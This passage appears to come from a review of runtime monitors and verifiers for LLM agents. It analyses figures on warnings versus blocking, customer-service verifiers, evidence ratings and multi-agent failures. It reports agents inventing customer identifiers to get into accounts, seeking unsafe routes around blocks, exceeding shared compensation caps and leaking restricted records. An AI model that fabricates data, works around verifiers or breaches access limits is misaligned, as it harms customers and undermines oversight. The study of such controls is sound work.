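| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stops the agent below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
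| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The fall from 40.63% to 14.07% is the 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour that Dantas and colleagues report in their review. They also mistakenly write that the completion rate stayed at 80.4%. It fell to 47.74%, which is 80.4% of its earlier value.

Warnings worked much better than stopping the agent. With warnings, the agent had half as many unsafe runs as under the mildest stopping rule and completed almost as many tasks. The strictest rule made the agent very safe, but mainly by preventing it from acting.

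Without a monitor, the two figures add up to 100%, apart from rounding, which suggests that unsafe runs didn't count as completed. If so, the last column already shows safe success rates, and every version of the monitor lowered them. The monitor would then have interrupted many runs that were going to end well.

Wang and Wei measured a monitor's false alarms in simulated driving. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no alarms on safe runs and warned of some violations more than 15 seconds ahead. At 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the earlier warnings don't show that it predicted violations better.

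#### Customer-service agents

Sah and colleagues report less encouraging figures. They tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, for 2,970 runs in total. In one setup, the agent acted alone. In another, the same model also served as planner and verifier, and the verifier could reject an action up to three times before the system let it through. A further version gave the verifier the explicit policy rules, although all agents already had the policy in their instructions.

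The abstract reports that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. The full results don't support the idea that blocking ruined the agents' work, though a quick reading of these figures suggests it.

| Model and field | Agent alone: success | Agent alone: safe success | Verifier with rules: success | Verifier with rules: safe success |
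|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate (SSR) was close to zero without the verifier, and adding the verifier didn't lower it in any row. Dantas and colleagues list "Enforcement reduces SSR" as one of their main claims, but their only support is this study, which shows no such reduction. They also attribute the low rates to agents that look for another unsafe route after a block. That may happen, but it can't explain the low rates of agents that worked without a verifier.

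The main cause was agents making up identifiers. In one retail task, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but hesitated to share personal details. The agent, which had no verifier, searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted these details and let the agent into an account, and the run counted as a success. The equivalent in the shop would be a Reader inventing an order number that happens to exist.

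The 94% is also hard to interpret. It is the share of forbidden proposals that the verifier stopped in GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. The verifier rejected roughly 2,500 proposals across all the runs that used it. If those were 94% of the forbidden proposals, only about 160 would have got through. But an audit found made-up data in 93.7% of this model's retail runs, which means more than 600 runs with a verifier contained made-up data. The two figures therefore can't refer to the same violations. A verifier can stop 94% of violations under one definition and miss most of those under another.

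After an intervention, GPT-OSS-20B still completed about 21% of its airline tasks, and GLM-4-9B about 6% of its retail tasks. These rates are low, but the models also rarely succeeded without an intervention. Across all runs with a verifier, the success rate was 21.3% for runs with no rejections or technical errors, 18.7% for runs with only rejections, and 7.7% for runs with both. The effect on computation was clearer, since planning and verification multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax, while Dantas and colleagues use the term for the gap between blocked actions and safe completions.

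#### What the two studies say about formality

Neither study compares a formal rule with a prose one. Wang and Wei changed the monitor but kept the same definition of "unsafe". The verifier in the customer-service study was a language model that read its rules as text, so formal checking can't explain the results, good or bad.

The comparison between the verifier with explicit rules and the one without is the closest thing to a test of specification. The rules reduced the number of interventions in three of the four combinations of model and field, from 246 to 154 in one case, which suggests fewer needless objections. Safe success was slightly lower with the rules in three of the four. All the differences are small, and the agents had the policy in both conditions.

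Sah and colleagues propose a formal rule to address the made-up identifiers, under which a program would reject any identifier that had not appeared in an earlier tool result. They haven't tested the rule. It would need an exception for details the customer supplies, because otherwise the agent could never look up its first order. With that exception, the rule would have stopped the search for John Doe.

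Blocking doesn't have to reduce task success. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions while the model is writing a tool call, so that the model produces a permitted call instead of receiving a rejection. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. As with Soteria's perfect score, 100% conformance doesn't show that the rules were the right ones.

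### How certain is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues graded their nine main claims with GRADE, a system medical researchers use to rate evidence as High, Moderate, Low or Very Low. They started each claim at High and lowered it one level for each of these problems that applied: weaknesses in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions far from real use, and too little data.

Seven of the nine claims received a final rating of Very Low, including those about both studies above. A claim with this rating may still be true, but the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The 65.37% figure is therefore not a reliable basis for a budget.

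All seven claims lost three levels for the same three reasons, one of which applies automatically when a claim rests on a single study. Most claims in a field this young will therefore get the lowest rating, and the rating can't show which of the seven deserves the most trust. The two claims rated Moderate are the previous section's finding about valid syntax in temporal logic and the finding that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. Even these ratings are generous, because GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low. Dantas and colleagues invite readers who prefer that starting point to lower every rating by one level.

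The review may also have missed useful evidence. When the team repeated its search in September 2026, all three reviewers accepted 11 studies that the review doesn't include. Ten of those studies had been available at the time of the first search.

### Harms that no single agent commits

So far, each violation has been something that one agent did. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The paper identifies six ways a group can fail even when all the agents belong to one organization and there is no hostile outsider. For instance, agents may reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them, or each may pursue its own sensible goal and leave the group worse off.

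Suppose a customer returns a lamp that cost 180 euros. The manager has relaxed the ban on second refunds and now allows several refunds for one order, up to its price. One Payer sends 90 euros for the broken base, and another sends 90 euros for the missing shade. Each payment is below 100 euros, and together they don't exceed the price. No agent has broken a rule, but the shop has refunded 180 euros without the approval the manager wanted for large sums.

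The approval rule covered single payments, and she cared about totals. A better rule allows a new payment for an order only if

refunds already paid + new payment ≤ 100 euros,

or if an employee has approved the total. The first 90 euros pass, and the second payment brings the total to 180 and needs approval. The program that checks this must know about both Payers' payments.

If the customer bought two lamps for 90 euros in separate orders, the new rule still allows both refunds. A limit per customer would send the second refund to an employee, but it would do the same to every honest customer who returns two items. A formal language can express either rule, so the manager has to choose between them.

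#### Experiments with shared limits

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested a similar case. Five service agents dealt with the same customer one after another, and each could grant compensation up to its own limit. A separate policy capped the customer's total compensation. The agents could read the policy and look up earlier payments, but the total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. When the researchers increased the pressure to perform well, the agents paid more and checked the payment history less often.

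This was one of five simulated workplaces, in which the team analysed 1,158 runs with ten models for each risk. For every risk, the researchers wrote down an operation and a property it must preserve. A run scored 1 if the property held and 0 if it didn't, and the team left it unassessed if there wasn't enough evidence. A violation could count as an interaction failure only if the team could trace its cause to a point where agents meet, such as a hand-off or a review.

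In another of the workplaces, an agent passed an employee's question to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, the employee received information they were not entitled to see. The specialist could have asked what the employee was allowed to know, but it never did. It gave 73 improper answers, and the relaying agent forwarded 70 of them. The specialist had permission to read the records and the relaying agent had permission to reply, so checking each agent's own access would have found nothing wrong.

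Adding a reviewer does not reliably solve the problem. In one simulated incident, agents reviewed the evidence after someone wrongly blamed an outside vendor. The agents also blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the claim came from an intern, and in 20.0% when it came from a vice president with power over the reviewer. With the vice president, they also opened fewer of the records that would have corrected the error. In another experiment, agents chose who should review a contract. In 149 of 240 runs, they did not send it to the reviewer who had access to the policy needed to judge it.

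These rates don't show how often real companies would have such problems, because Ma and colleagues designed the workplaces to provoke them. Some of the verdicts came from a language model, though a program identified broken caps directly from the payment records.

#### What the repairs changed

The team then had one agent diagnose each failure from the records, another change the workflow's controls, and a third review the change. For the restricted records, the repair passed the original employee's permissions along with the question, so the specialist could no longer use its own wider access to answer. In 20 new runs, it disclosed nothing improper, and the employee got a response every time. The repaired compensation workflow stayed under the cap in all 20 new runs. Across all five workplaces, the failure each repair targeted occurred in 3 of 100 new runs.

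These results support both sides of the argument about specifications. The repair for the restricted records was a permission, and writing it did not require defining the employee's whole task. But the researchers could recognize the failure and test the repair only because they had first stated what the group as a whole must preserve. Permissions set separately for each agent had allowed the disclosure.

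The retests used only one set-up for each repair, so other models might get around the new controls. The diagnosing agent also examined the 100 new runs of the repaired workflows and reported 30 findings outside the failures under test. A later review classed 14 of these as related risks that the repairs had not addressed.
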